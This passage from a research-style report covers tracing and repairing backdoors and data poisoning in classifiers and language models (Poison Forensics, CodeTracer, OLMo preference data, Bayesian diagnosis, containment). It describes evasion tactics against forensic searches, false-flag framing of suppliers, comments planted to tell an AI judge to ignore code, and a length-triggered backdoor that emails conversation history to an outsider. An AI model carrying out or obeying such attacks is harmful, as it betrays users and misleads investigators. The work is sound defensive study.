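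|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 | 1 − 10 = −9 | (−9 × −9) ÷ 10 = 8.1 | 9.5 |
| One of the 0s | 1 − 0 = 1 | (−9 × 1) ÷ 10 = −0.9 | −0.99 |

The estimates are slightly off, but they correctly identify the 10 as the cause.

The formula is much harder to apply to large neural networks. *H* has a row and a column for every weight. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) also points out that the formula assumes the loss is convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which is not true of a neural network's loss. Some methods reduce the computation by leaving out *H* and comparing the gradients directly, sometimes adding up the results over several checkpoints.

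Shan and colleagues tried influence functions on a simple backdoor in a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images. Precision and recall were both below 69%. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

### Why poisoned examples score low individually

Shan and colleagues attribute the poor result to poisoned examples acting as a group. An attack usually needs a critical mass of examples, as Boisvert and colleagues found, and each one contributes little. If a backdoor needs 100 examples and an attacker has planted 200, retraining without any one of them would leave 199, so the backdoor would still work. Even a perfect influence calculation would therefore give every poisoned example a score near zero.

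Copies of a planted passage in a model's input cause the same problem, and Shapley values helped in that case. Calculating them for training data would require retraining the model at every step. Testing every possible subset is also infeasible, since even 100 examples have more than 10³⁰ subsets.

### Poison Forensics, step by step

Shan and colleagues developed a method that looks for the groups of training examples responsible for a bad output. It starts by treating the whole dataset as suspect, then repeatedly rules out a part that the output doesn't depend on. They built it for classifiers, models that assign an input to a category, so the bad output is a wrong label.

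1. **Map the examples by their effect on the weights.** For each training example, the method calculates how the weights in the model's last layer would shift if the model had to "forget" it. Forgetting means giving every category the same probability for that example. Examples that cause similar shifts end up close together on the map.
2. **Split the map into two clusters.** A standard algorithm called k-means groups nearby examples.
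3. **Unlearn one cluster.** The method briefly trains a copy of the model to forget the examples in that cluster while keeping its answers on the rest of the data. Unlearning can also serve as a repair, but here it is only a test.
4. **Check the bad output again.** If the copy considers the wrong label at least as probable as the original model did, the cluster is innocent and the method removes it from suspicion.
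5. **Repeat with what is left.** When the method can't split or clear anything more, it reports the remaining examples as poison.

The condition in step 4 is:

loss(original model) ≥ loss(model without the cluster)

With a simple backdoor on CIFAR-10, the original model's average loss for the wrong label was 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 91% for that label. After unlearning an innocent cluster, the loss was 0.02, or about 98%. After unlearning a poisoned cluster, it was 6.91, or about 0.1%. Because the gap is so large, the method needs only a yes-or-no answer for each cluster and doesn't have to measure how much any single example contributed.

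Removing innocent data makes the wrong label more probable because poisoned data then makes up a larger share of what remains. Shan and colleagues prove a version of this for a model that fits its data as well as possible. Their proof for training on a limited sample assumes a convex loss, so the evidence that the method works on real neural networks is mainly experimental.

### How well it worked on images and malware

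The team tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, covering six attacks on image classifiers and a malware detector, with 1,000 bad outputs for each combination. Precision was between 98.4% and 99.8%, and recall between 96.8% and 99.9%. A search took from two minutes to about three and a half hours on a machine with one GPU. The method achieved these results with the share of poisoned examples ranging from 10% down to 0.01%, which for CIFAR-10 is about five images.

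The examples that the method missed also tended to contribute less to the attack. In one attack, a pair of glasses made a face-recognition model misidentify the wearer, and the method missed about 3% of the poisoned photographs. When the team repeated the attack without the missed photographs, its success rate fell by only 0.08%. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen poisoned photographs lowered it by 1.02%.

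They then assumed an attacker who knew the whole system and tried to evade it. The attacker could make poisoned examples affect the weights more like clean ones, add harmless examples to fill the gap between the two clusters, split the poison into separate groups, or combine two triggers. Evasion generally weakened the attack faster than it weakened the search. With a backdoor in another face-recognition model, adding 10,000 harmless examples cut precision from 99.8% to 94.1%, but cut the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 21%. The 5.7-point drop in precision is larger than the effect of less than 4% that the paper's summary reports for the best countermeasure.

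Other researchers have since reported weaknesses in this method. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) report in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* that it works less well when some categories have many more training examples than others. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) argue in *UTrace* that an attacker can exploit the difference between the quick unlearning in step 3 and real retraining. Both groups were proposing their own methods, but the second objection applies to any search that relies on approximate unlearning.

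### Telling poison from an ordinary mistake

A classifier can mislabel an input even when its training data contains no poison. The label may be an ordinary error, or someone may have altered the input to fool the model, which is called an evasion attack. Shan and colleagues suggest that the first round of their search can distinguish these cases from poisoning.

The method assumes that an ordinary mistake or an evasion attack depends on fine details of what the model learned from all its data, so unlearning any large part of the data should change the result. A poisoned output depends on one group of examples and survives the loss of the others. If the first round finds a cluster that can be unlearned without making the wrong label less probable, the method clears that cluster and continues the search. If the wrong label becomes less probable whichever cluster is unlearned, the method concludes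 that poison wasn't the cause and stops.

The team tested this on four kinds of evasion attack and on ordinary mistakes, with 100 events of each kind for each of five datasets. The method attributed none of these 2,500 events to poison.

That is a strong result, but it covers only errors that aren't caused by a particular group of examples. An accidentally mislabelled batch could support a wrong answer in the same way as poison, and the method would probably report it as poison.

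The method also assumes that the attacker could change only the training data, and Shan and colleagues exclude attacks that alter the weights directly. After such an attack, the search might still end with a cluster of training examples that it couldn't rule out as the cause. They did not test this, so the operator should compare the deployed weights with the final checkpoint before running the search.

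They also warn of "false flag" attacks, in which someone crafts an input so that the search leads to an innocent supplier's data. They therefore want reliable records of each example's source and a human check before anyone acts on an accusation.

### CodeTracer

A language model's bad output is text, so an investigator can use it to search the training data. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) did this for code-completion models. Their tool, CodeTracer, needs the prompt, the bad completion and the fine-tuning data. It doesn't need gradients, which providers of large models don't usually keep.

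1. **Fingerprint.** A general-purpose language model, GPT-4.1 by default, reads the prompt and the completion and describes the unsafe behaviour in a fixed format. The description includes the type of weakness, its simplest form, ways to disguise it and the exact snippet of code. In the paper's example, the completion loaded a web-template library under a false name and used it without the normal protection against hostile content. The fingerprint also gave the undisguised version of this code.
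2. **Retrieval.** A smaller model converts code into lists of numbers, so that similar code gets similar numbers. CodeTracer splits every training file into functions, compares each function with the snippet, and ranks the file by its best match. It keeps the top 500 files. Without the split, a few bad lines in a long file would have little effect on the comparison.
3. **Judgement.** GPT-4.1 reads each of the 500 files alongside the fingerprint and decides whether the file shows the same unsafe behaviour.

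For seven of the eight attacks, the team fine-tuned CodeGen, an open model from Salesforce, on 80,000 clean Python files from GitHub and 20 poisoned ones. The eighth attack used 140 poisoned files because it needed seven variants of each. Each attack taught the model one of three unsafe habits: using web templates without protection, switching off certificate checks, or opening a service to every network the computer is connected to.

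In the main tests, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. A search took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. With 8 million clean files instead of 80,000, it still missed at most 2%. It missed about 1% in most of the ordinary tests with one unsafe habit. For the same habit, padding the malicious functions with irrelevant code raised that share to 5%, and planting comments that told the judge to ignore the code raised it to 2%.

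Poison Forensics missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files in the same experiments. Gao and colleagues explain that attackers write poisoned code to resemble ordinary code, so the poisoned files don't form a separate cluster. The comparison somewhat favours CodeTracer, because Poison Forensics was designed for classifiers and several of the other nine methods were designed to trace retrieved documents. Still, it is good evidence that the 2022 results don't carry over to language models without changes.

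CodeTracer assumes the base model is clean. If the backdoor came with the base model, CodeTracer would still pick the 500 most similar fine-tuning files and judge each one, and any that contained the unsafe habit could look responsible. The operator should therefore test the base model before using it. One search also can't find every poisoned file if an attacker planted more than 500.

### Twenty poisoned files among 80,000

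A low error rate can be misleading when poison is rare. Suppose a tool finds all 20 poisoned files and wrongly flags only 1% of the 80,000 clean ones. That 1% is 800 files, so:

precision = 20 ÷ (20 + 800) ≈ 2.4%

About 41 files would be on the list for every poisoned one. The false positive rate has to be far below 1% before most of the flagged files are guilty:

| Clean files wrongly flagged | False alarms | Precision |
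|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 20% |
| 0.01% | 8 | 71% |

Gao and colleagues report CodeTracer's false positive rate as 0.00, but it wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test. For the attacks with 20 poisoned files, that is a precision of about 22% to 44%, so most of the flagged files were clean. The list is still useful, because someone can read 45 to 92 files in a day or so, but not 80,000. However, a file's presence on the list would be a poor basis for accusing whoever supplied it.

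The rate is also low partly because the judge checks only 500 files. Even if it flagged them all, it would wrongly flag only about 0.6% of the clean data.

### Does removing the examples end the fault?

A training example's resemblance to a bad output doesn't prove that it caused the output. Unsafe practices such as disabling certificate checks also appear in ordinary public code, so a clean file may contain code that does this without having taught the model to do it in response to a trigger.

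One of CodeTracer's experiments put poison from four attacks in the training data at once, with only one attack responsible for the bad completion. CodeTracer missed at most 2% of the responsible files, with a false positive rate again printed as 0.00. But if each of the other three attacks contributed 20 files, wrongly flagging all 60 would add less than 0.1 percentage points to that rate. The printed figure therefore can't show whether CodeTracer distinguished the responsible files from the other attacks' files.

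Retraining without the flagged examples directly tests whether they caused the problem. The attacks by Gao and colleagues originally worked on 17% to 89% of the prompts they targeted, but on at most 3% after the team retrained without the files that CodeTracer had flagged. Removing the files that other methods had flagged often made little difference, which provides a rough control. So CodeTracer's list contained the cause, although the clean files on it may have played no part.

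For a real incident, an operator could compare three kinds of retrained model, each with several random seeds:

| Training data | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Original data without the flagged examples | Whether the fault needs them |
| Original data without the same number of randomly chosen examples | Whether removing any data, or simply retraining, would have had the same effect |
| Trusted data with the flagged examples added | Whether they can cause the fault without other bad examples |

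Removing the suspected examples may stop the fault even if the list is incomplete, or fail to stop it even if every example on the list is poisoned, because a backdoor may require a minimum number of poisoned examples. Suppose it works with 100 but not with 80. If an attacker planted 120 and the operator removes 40 of them, the fault disappears, but 80 remain in the data and a few more in the next update could bring it back. If the attacker planted 200 and the operator removes 80 of them, the fault continues because 120 remain.

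### A harmful behaviour with no attacker

Xiao and Aranguri used retraining in this way to trace a fault that nobody had planted. They studied OLMo 2, an open model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate checkpoints. Before preference training, the 7-billion-parameter version almost always refused harmful requests. Afterwards it still refused them on their own, but complied about 7.6% of the time if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. Standard safety tests would probably miss this because they don't usually add formatting instructions to harmful requests.

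They traced the behaviour by comparing the model's internal activity, using the checkpoint from before preference training:

- behaviour direction = average activity for the new, harmful answer − average activity for the old refusal
- example direction = average activity for the preferred answer − average activity for the rejected answer

The probing vector was the average of the behaviour direction over 150 prompts. Each training example was a pair of answers, and its score was the cosine of the angle between its direction and the probing vector. A score near 1 means that the pair pushed the model towards the harmful behaviour, a score near 0 means that it had little effect on that behaviour, and a negative score means that it pushed the model away from it. Comparing all 378,341 pairs cost about $30.

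The researchers discovered this previously unknown behaviour by calculating these directions for a random sample of users' prompts and training pairs, then looking for groups of prompts that matched the same groups of pairs. One group of prompts contained harmful requests that the model had begun to answer. In the matching training pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

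An automated process produced those pairs, although they look like sabotage. OLMo's developers collected answers from 20 language models, had GPT-4o grade them, and used the highest-scoring answer, which was sometimes the harmful one, as the preferred answer.

To test whether the pairs were the cause, Xiao and Aranguri removed the highest-ranked ones and repeated the preference training. They compared their method with three others: choosing pairs at random, comparing gradients, and asking a language model which answer was more toxic. The table gives the share of harmful answers after retraining. The original model's share was 7.6%.

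| How they chose the pairs | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Comparing gradients | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Toxicity judge | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Probing vector | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Removing random pairs changed little, so the other rows improved because of which pairs the methods removed, not because there was less data. This is much stronger evidence of cause than a high similarity score. The ranking of the methods is less certain. The random row varies by 1.5 points for no obvious reason, and the paper's margins of error cover differences between prompts but not between training runs. The probing vector's lead over the toxicity judge at 30,000 pairs is smaller than 1.5 points, and at 3,000 pairs the judge did better.

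They also tried keeping the pairs but swapping the preferred and rejected answers. Swapping the answers in the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful answers to 1.7%. But doing the same to 30,000 random pairs reduced them to 5.0%, so part of the improvement didn't come from choosing the right pairs. Swapping also lowered the model's score on a school mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68%, whereas removing pairs did no clear harm.

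The experiment shows that the list of 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the dataset, contained much of the cause. Nobody counted how many of those pairs were bad, so the list's precision is unknown. The experiment also covers only one harmful behaviour in one family of models, because few developers publish the data and checkpoints that such a test requires.

### Tracing contributors instead of examples

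An operator can sometimes identify a bad supplier without being sure of any single example. Suppose 60 contributors each wrote 1,000 of the support company's 60,000 conversations, and one of them planted 40 bad ones. A tool that finds all 40 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce about 600 false alarms, so only about 6% of the flagged conversations would be bad. But the dishonest contributor would have about 50 flagged conversations, compared with about ten for each honest contributor. If false alarms occur at random, an honest contributor would almost never reach 30. In practice, false alarms may be concentrated, for instance in the work of someone who writes mostly about the subject of the attack, so the operator would still need to read the flagged conversations.

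Xiao and Aranguri also found that, of the 20 models that had written OLMo's training answers, some had answers among the highest-ranked pairs much more often than others. Removing all the data from the four most over-represented models and retraining cut harmful answers to 2.3%, or to 1.2% with a variant of the ranking method. They did not report what happens after removing the data from four randomly chosen models, so this result lacks the control that supported their earlier one.

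In federated learning, an investigator can often trace a bad output only to a participant, because participants train a shared model on their own private data and send a central server only the resulting changes to the weights. Jia and colleagues score each participant by adding up how much its changes, at saved points in training, made the bad output more probable. Honest participants can also score high if they hold many genuine examples of the category that the attacker chose, so the method calculates a second score with an unrelated input. An honest participant's changes tend to favour the category for that input too, while an attacker's mainly affect the targeted input. Rose and colleagues study a related form of joint training, in which encryption keeps the servers from reading anyone's data. They score each data owner using the examples whose gradients best match that of the bad output.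 They chose this over unlearning one owner's data at a time because an attacker can give the same poison to two owners, so removing one owner's data leaves the other copy in place.

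## How do the findings add up to a diagnosis?

An investigator may have half a dozen results that seem to point to different causes. To combine them, the investigator has to estimate how probable each result would be under each possible cause. Even an alarming result doesn't help identify the cause if it is equally probable under all of them.

### What each cause predicts

The table assumes that there is only one cause, that the saved requests contain the trigger, and that nobody has altered the reference copies. Each prediction has a letter:

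- M: at least one study has measured it.
- L: it follows logically from the assumptions.
- P: it is only plausible.

| Test | Fault outside the weights | Poisoned fine-tuning data | Tampered fine-tuning job | Weights altered after training | Faulty base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the prompt, template and documents | Fault stops (L) | Continues (P) | Continues (P) | Continues (P) | Continues (P) |
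| Compare the deployed weights with the final checkpoint | Match (L) | Match (L) | Match (L) | Differ (L) | Match (L) |
| Run the failing requests on the base model | No fault (L) | No fault (L) | No fault (L) | No fault (L) | Fault appears or stays dormant (M) |
| Rerun the approved job | No fault (L) | Usually returns (M) | No fault (L) | No fault (L) | Usually returns (M) |
| Rerun the job with trusted data | No fault (L) | No fault (L) | No fault (L) | No fault (L) | Usually returns (M) |
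| Search the approved data for the cause | Lookalikes at most (P) | Finds most bad examples (M) | Lookalikes at most (P) | Lookalikes at most (P) | Lookalikes at most (P) |
| Draw out memorised text | No bad examples (L) | Bad examples from some models (M) | Bad examples from some models (P) | None from one direct edit (M) | Bad examples from some models (P) |
| Look for outliers in the difference from the base model | Flagged (M) | Flagged (M) | Flagged (P) | Flagged (M) | Flagged (P) |

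The first row has four P's because replacing a prompt or document that contains a backdoor's trigger also stops the failure.

A measured result may still be far from certain. The result "usually returns" is based on the backdoored base models that Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned and, for poisoned data, partly on the OLMo reruns with random examples removed. The column for tampered jobs has no M's because none of the studies described so far ran these tests on a tampered job.

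The last row can't be used to tell any of the causes apart, because Tanveer's weight check flagged even a harmlessly fine-tuned model. The row on memorised text also calls for caution, because he reports that editing the matrix that converts tokens into numbers gave different results from the direct edit in the table.

### Four tests for ten pairs

Five causes make ten pairs, and four of the tests are enough to separate them all:

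| Test | Pairs it separates |
|---|---|
| Replace the prompt, template and documents | A fault outside the weights from each of the other four causes |
| Compare the deployed weights with the final checkpoint | Weights altered after training from poisoned data, a tampered job and a faulty base model |
| Rerun the approved job | A tampered job from poisoned data and from a faulty base model |
| Rerun the job with trusted data | Poisoned data from a faulty base model |

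The other tests can't replace these four, because a faulty base model can look clean if its backdoor is dormant, and a clean dataset can contain harmless examples that resemble poisoned ones. They are still useful because running the base model takes minutes, while a rerun may take days, and searching the data can identify the supplier.

### Who can run each test

| Access | Tests available | Causes it usually can't separate |
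|---|---|---|
| Customer using an API | Replace its own prompt, documents and tools; try the same model on another platform; compare answers statistically; watch for changes over time | The four causes in the weights |
| Company with the weights but no training records | The customer's tests, plus a full swap test, a hash comparison with the publisher's copy and scans for triggers and memorised text | Poisoned data, a tampered job and a faulty base model |
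| Developer with data, code and checkpoints | All the tests in the first table | Causes inside a base model that someone else trained |

Many companies have different levels of access to different stages of a model's training. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model has full records of its own training but may know nothing about the pretraining. A firm that uses a fine-tuning service has the data but not the weights, so it can repeat the fine-tuning but can't compare the weight files.

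An API customer therefore depends on the provider for most of the diagnosis. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) advises companies to use their contracts with model providers to define each party's role in an incident. A customer could also use such a contract to require specific tests, such as comparing the deployed weights with the final checkpoint.

### An invented case

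Suppose a firm fine-tunes an open-weight model on 80,000 coding examples, a quarter of them from an outside supplier, and sells the result as a programming assistant. A customer notices that when a request mentions Meridian, a payment product, the assistant writes code that switches off certificate checks. The firm reproduces the fault in 60% of requests that mention Meridian and in almost none that don't. A swap test shows that the fault is in the weights, which leaves four possible causes.

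The firm, the product and all the probabilities below are illustrative. The firm starts with these:

- bad examples in the approved fine-tuning data: 60%
- faulty base model: 20%
- tampered fine-tuning job: 10%
- weights altered after training: 10%

The first figure is the highest because it includes ordinary insecure code that nobody planted. The firm then updates the probabilities after each test using Bayes' rule:

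new probability of a cause = (old probability × chance of the result under that cause) ÷ (sum of the same product for all causes)

**The base model writes safe code for Meridian.** A sound base model would do this, so the finding has a probability of 1 under the three causes other than a faulty base model. A faulty base model could also do this if it had a dormant backdoor, and the firm puts that chance at 0.5. Multiplying each cause's previous probability by these values gives 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 0.9. Dividing each by 0.9 lowers the probability of a faulty base model from 20% to 11% and raises that of bad data to 67%.

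**The deployed weights match the final checkpoint.** If an intruder had altered the weights after training, the two would match only if the intruder had also replaced the checkpoint. The firm puts the chance of that at 5%. The probability of altered weights therefore falls to 0.6%, and the probability of bad data rises to 75%. The tampered job and the faulty base model are at 12% each.

**Three reruns of the approved job show no fault.** The firm would expect this if someone had tampered with the original job or altered the weights afterwards. It assumes that a fault caused by the data or the base model would have a 90% chance of reappearing in each rerun, so the chance of three clean reruns would be 0.001.

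Each product in the table is the starting probability multiplied by all three chances. The products add up to 0.1057, and dividing each one by that total gives the final column.

| Cause | Start | Base model is safe | Weights match | Three clean reruns | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad approved data | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 0.6% |
| Faulty base model | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.1% |
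| Tampered job | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 94.6% |
| Weights altered afterwards | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.005 | 4.7% |

After two tests, bad data was six times as probable as a tampered job. The reruns made a tampered job the more probable cause, because they were the first test in which the two causes would lead to different results. The firm should now check which dataset the original job loaded and who had access to the job.

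### Changing one assumption

The 90% figure for the reruns is a guess, probably too high if the data held barely enough poison, and the diagnosis depends heavily on it. Here is the same calculation with other values:

| Chance that one rerun reproduces the fault | Chance of three clean reruns | Bad approved data | Tampered job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.001 | 0.6% | 95% |
| 50% | 0.125 | 39% | 52% |
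| 30% | 0.343 | 60% | 29% |

The two causes are equally probable when the chance is about 45%. With the same test results, a firm that assumed 90% would look for an intruder, and one that assumed 30% would question its data suppliers.

More reruns would help, but slowly. If the chance is 30%, it takes 14 clean reruns before a tampered job is at least 19 times as probable as bad data. A test that doesn't depend on that chance may take less effort. For example, the firm could search the approved data for anything that links Meridian to unsafe code. If the chance of finding nothing is 10% with bad data and 90% with any other cause, then finding nothing raises the probability of a tampered job from 29% to 62%, even with the pessimistic figure for the reruns.

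Multiplying the chances also assumes that, for any given cause, the test results are independent of each other. That may be false here, because an intruder who could replace the final checkpoint could perhaps also edit the approved dataset, and both the second and third tests would then mislead the firm. Keeping the two copies in separate storage, under different accounts, makes the assumption more likely to hold.

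### What a scanner verdict is worth

The strength of a test result can be expressed as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of the result if the model is bad ÷ chance of the result if the model is clean

A result with a ratio of 1 gives the investigator no evidence either way. Neural Sentinel's scanner rated all five backdoored models and all 17 clean ones "suspicious" or worse, so the ratio for that result is (5/5) ÷ (17/17) = 1. Tanveer's test gives no ratio for a "clean" verdict because no model received that verdict.

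The scanner rated four of the five backdoored models "backdoored", but none of the clean ones. Dividing 4/5 by 0/17 would give an infinite ratio, as if the verdict were proof. But 17 models are too few to show that the scanner never raises a false alarm. If its true false alarm rate is *f*, the chance of no false alarms on 17 clean models is (1 − *f*)^17. The highest rate for which this chance is still at least 5% is:

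*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/17) ≈ 16%

The one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.16, which gives a ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.16, or about 5. Microsoft's scanner has a detection rate of 87% and an upper limit of 21%, so its ratio is about 4.

The ratio of 5 uses a cautious estimate of the false alarm rate, so the true ratio could be much higher. It could also be lower, because five backdoored models are too few to measure the detection rate precisely. A scanner that detects only 34% of such models would still catch at least four out of five about one time in 20, and the ratio would then be about 2. The scanner may also do worse on models that Tanveer didn't use to adjust its rules.

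To use the ratio, the operator converts the starting probability to odds and multiplies them by 5:

| Probability of a backdoor before the scan | Odds before | Odds after "backdoored" | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 5 to 99 | 5% |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 5 to 4 | 56% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 83% |

If a company routinely scans downloaded models and perhaps one in 100 is bad, the verdict is a reason to look further. Larger tests would make the verdict more informative. At the same detection rate, testing 59 clean models without a false alarm would support a ratio of 16, and testing 299 would support a ratio of 80.

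In the Meridian case, the scanner would add almost nothing because the firm already knows the fault is in the weights, and all four remaining causes could have put a backdoor there. The scanner might not even give its strongest verdict. Tanveer edited a GPT-2 model to produce planted text, and the edit worked, but the scanner rated the model only "suspicious" because the text didn't request an action.

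### Two entry points at once

The calculation for the Meridian case allowed for only one cause. Suppose instead that the approved data held 80 bad examples and an intruder added 20 more when the job ran. If the backdoor formed somewhere between 80 and 100 examples, as one did for Boisvert and colleagues, reruns with the approved data would show no backdoor. The firm would correctly conclude that someone had tampered with the job, but would keep using a dataset that needed only a few more bad examples to cause the same backdoor.

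To allow for this, the firm can add "bad data and a tampered job" to its list of causes. It shouldn't treat the two as independent when setting the starting probability, since one person with access to both systems could be responsible. The reruns can't distinguish this combination from tampering alone, so the firm would also have to search the approved data, even though that data seemed to pass the test.

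How often the model fails can also reveal a second cause. If the deployed model fails on 60% of Meridian requests but the reruns fail on only 20%, the approved materials may explain only part of the problem. Training runs vary, so the firm should check whether 60% lies outside the range of several reruns. Anthropic had similar trouble diagnosing three overlapping bugs.

### Evidence planted to blame a supplier

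Now suppose the firm finds 40 unsafe Meridian examples in the dataset under its outside supplier's name. The firm might put the chance of this finding at 0.9 if the supplier is guilty, and at 0.05 if the supplier is innocent and nobody is trying to frame it. The likelihood ratio would then be 18.

But an intruder who can edit the dataset can also edit the column that names the source. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the real culprit would frame the supplier, and that the firm would be just as likely to find planted examples as real ones. If the supplier is innocent, the chance of the discovery is then:

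0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305

The ratio falls from 18 to about 3. The discovery still counts against the supplier, but it would raise a starting probability of 20% to only about 42%.

Evidence that the intruder couldn't have forged is much stronger. The supplier should have its own copy of the data it delivered, and the firm may have recorded a hash of the data when it arrived. If the hash matches the supplier's copy and that copy doesn't contain the 40 examples, someone added them after delivery. The firm can also check whether the model ever trained on them. If they entered the dataset only after training, the model should predict them no better than similar text it has never seen, and retraining without them shouldn't affect the fault. Neither of these two checks is conclusive alone, because a model may learn little from a single example.

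Comparing copies of the dataset won't expose the "false flag" inputs that Shan and colleagues warned of, because the supplier's examples are genuine. The investigator should trace several independently reported failures and see whether they lead to the same examples.

The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can also exploit the AI tools investigators use for forensic analysis, and suggests running them in isolated environments. Isolation limits the damage such a tool can do, but planted instructions can still distort its findings, as they apparently did with RAGForensics.

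### Missing logs

A missing log is suspicious only if tampering would make it more likely to be missing. If the firm deletes all training logs after 30 days and the job ran three months ago, the log would be gone whether or not anyone had tampered with the system, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If every other log from that week still exists, the missing log is much stronger evidence of tampering. If there were a 50% chance that an intruder would delete the log and a 2% chance of losing it by accident, the ratio would be 25.

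If a firm can't run a test, it should leave that test out of the calculation rather than count it as a pass. Which two causes it then can't tell apart depends on which record is missing. If the firm in the Meridian case hadn't kept the final checkpoint, it couldn't have compared the weights, and the other two tests would have left a tampered job and weights altered after training at about 50% each. Without the approved dataset, it couldn't have done the reruns, and bad data would have remained the most probable cause at 75%.

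Other records can sometimes fill the gap. A backup of the server may contain the original weights, the cloud provider's bills may show when a job ran and for how long, and the supplier may still have the data. The Coalition for Secure AI accepts that no company can store everything and recommends deciding at the design stage what to keep. The table of pairs can help with that decision. The hash of the final checkpoint takes up almost no space and separates three pairs, while a full copy of the approved data, code and base model makes both kinds of rerun possible.

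### Incident-response guidance

Security organisations have begun to publish guidance for AI incidents, which often starts by warning that root causes are hard to find. Japan's AI safety institute points out that the internal logic of AI systems is difficult to understand. Microsoft argues that investigators can no longer simply replay a failure and fix the responsible line of code, because the same prompt may produce a different answer the next day. This variation is a good reason to measure failure rates over many runs. But Anthropic's compiler bug and Grok's obsolete instructions were both defects that engineers could find and remove, so Microsoft's claim that the root cause "is not a line of code" is too broad.

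The Coalition for Secure AI's advice is strongest on preserving evidence. The coalition recommends that investigators copy the weights and the document database before containing an incident, record every containment step, and keep the model's raw outputs, because the model may not produce them again. It sorts root causes into data, model, infrastructure and policy. It also recommends trying to reproduce the attack before returning the system to service.

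The framework gives much less guidance on choosing between causes. Its sample playbook for data poisoning has only two steps: scanning the training set for unusual distributions or labels, and having a person review the scores. These steps can't detect a tampered training job that used extra data from outside the approved set. They may also miss poisoned data that resembles ordinary data, as in the code-completion attacks that CodeTracer traced. Elsewhere the framework recommends rolling back to a secure version of the model, but the operator can't tell which versions are secure without knowing when the fault entered.

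OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), from a non-profit group that publishes security advice, comes closer to a diagnostic table. It lists warning signs for each layer of an AI system and tries to distinguish AI incidents from ordinary computer intrusions. However, for the model layer it lists a hash mismatch under both headings, so a mismatch alone can't show which kind of incident occurred. The guide also lists a change in behaviour after retraining on new data as a sign of data poisoning. But such a change can follow retraining on clean data, which is when the backdoors that Hu and colleagues studied first showed clearly.

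Attack categories can blur the distinction between entry points. One entry in OWASP's list of the ten main risks covers both "data and model poisoning". OWASP also matches each layer to techniques in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and lists many of the same techniques under both the model and the code used to build it. Slides on AI incidents from NIST, the US standards agency, list data poisoning separately from supply-chain compromise but include datasets in the second category, so a poisoned dataset from a supplier belongs in both.

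These categories help organisations report incidents and assign staff to them, which doesn't require knowing the precise cause. To find the cause, an investigator needs to know what evidence each possible cause would produce and how often each test is wrong. Neither the Coalition for Secure AI's investigation steps nor OWASP's diagnostic criteria give error rates or explain how to combine conflicting results.

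## Can the fault be removed without retraining?

An operator who has traced a fault to the weights will usually want to remove the fault and keep the model. Researchers have published several methods for attempting this on language models. A few have nearly eliminated a particular backdoor, but a method that works on one backdoor often fails on others, and the usual way of scoring repairs overstates how well they work.

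Any repair takes time, so the operator first has to contain the fault. Containment uses a safeguard to limit the harm but leaves the faulty weights unchanged, so a backdoor comes back as soon as someone runs them without the safeguard. A repair changes the weights so that the model no longer misbehaves.

### Containing the fault

Taking the model offline is the surest form of containment and the most disruptive. If the service has to keep running, the operator can block the inputs that trigger the fault. The firm in the Meridian case could refuse every request that mentions Meridian. It could also reject any generated code that switches off certificate checks. This would work even if nobody had identified the trigger, but it would stop only that one behaviour.

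Filtering out suspicious words fails if the trigger isn't in the words. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors triggered by input length and tested ONION, a filter that deletes words that look out of place. Even with ONION at its most aggressive setting, the attack succeeded 90.5% of the time. The small improvement came only because the deletions shortened some inputs to below the trigger length.

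Detectors that examine how the model processes an input may make better filters. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports near-perfect AUROC scores at separating triggered from ordinary inputs in three kinds of backdoored language model, including one built to evade detectors that read internal activity. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. It doesn't measure how many ordinary requests a filter would refuse, and that number can be large. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), a detector caught 92.4% of 1,500 triggered examples in one task but also flagged 9.93% of the clean ones, so a service that blocked every flagged input would refuse about one legitimate request in ten.

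An operator who can't recognise the trigger can still limit what the model can do. In one experiment by Wen and colleagues, a model held ordinary conversations but tried to email the conversation history to an outsider once they grew long enough. It did this in 1% of trials below 500 tokens and 75% of those at 700 tokens or more. Removing the email tool, or having a person approve each message, would stop the email, though the model could still reveal private text in its answers. Ending conversations at 500 tokens would also have prevented nearly all the leaks, but only an operator who already suspected that length was the trigger would think of it.

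### Four kinds of repair

The main methods differ in what the operator has to know before starting:

| Repair | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean data | Trains the model further and relies on new examples to overwrite the fault | Trusted examples, ideally some with the trigger and a correct answer |
| Pruning | Sets suspicious units inside the model to zero | Ordinary inputs and a rule for recognising suspicious units |
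| Unlearning | Adjusts the weights to undo the effect of chosen training examples | The poisoned examples, or some of them |
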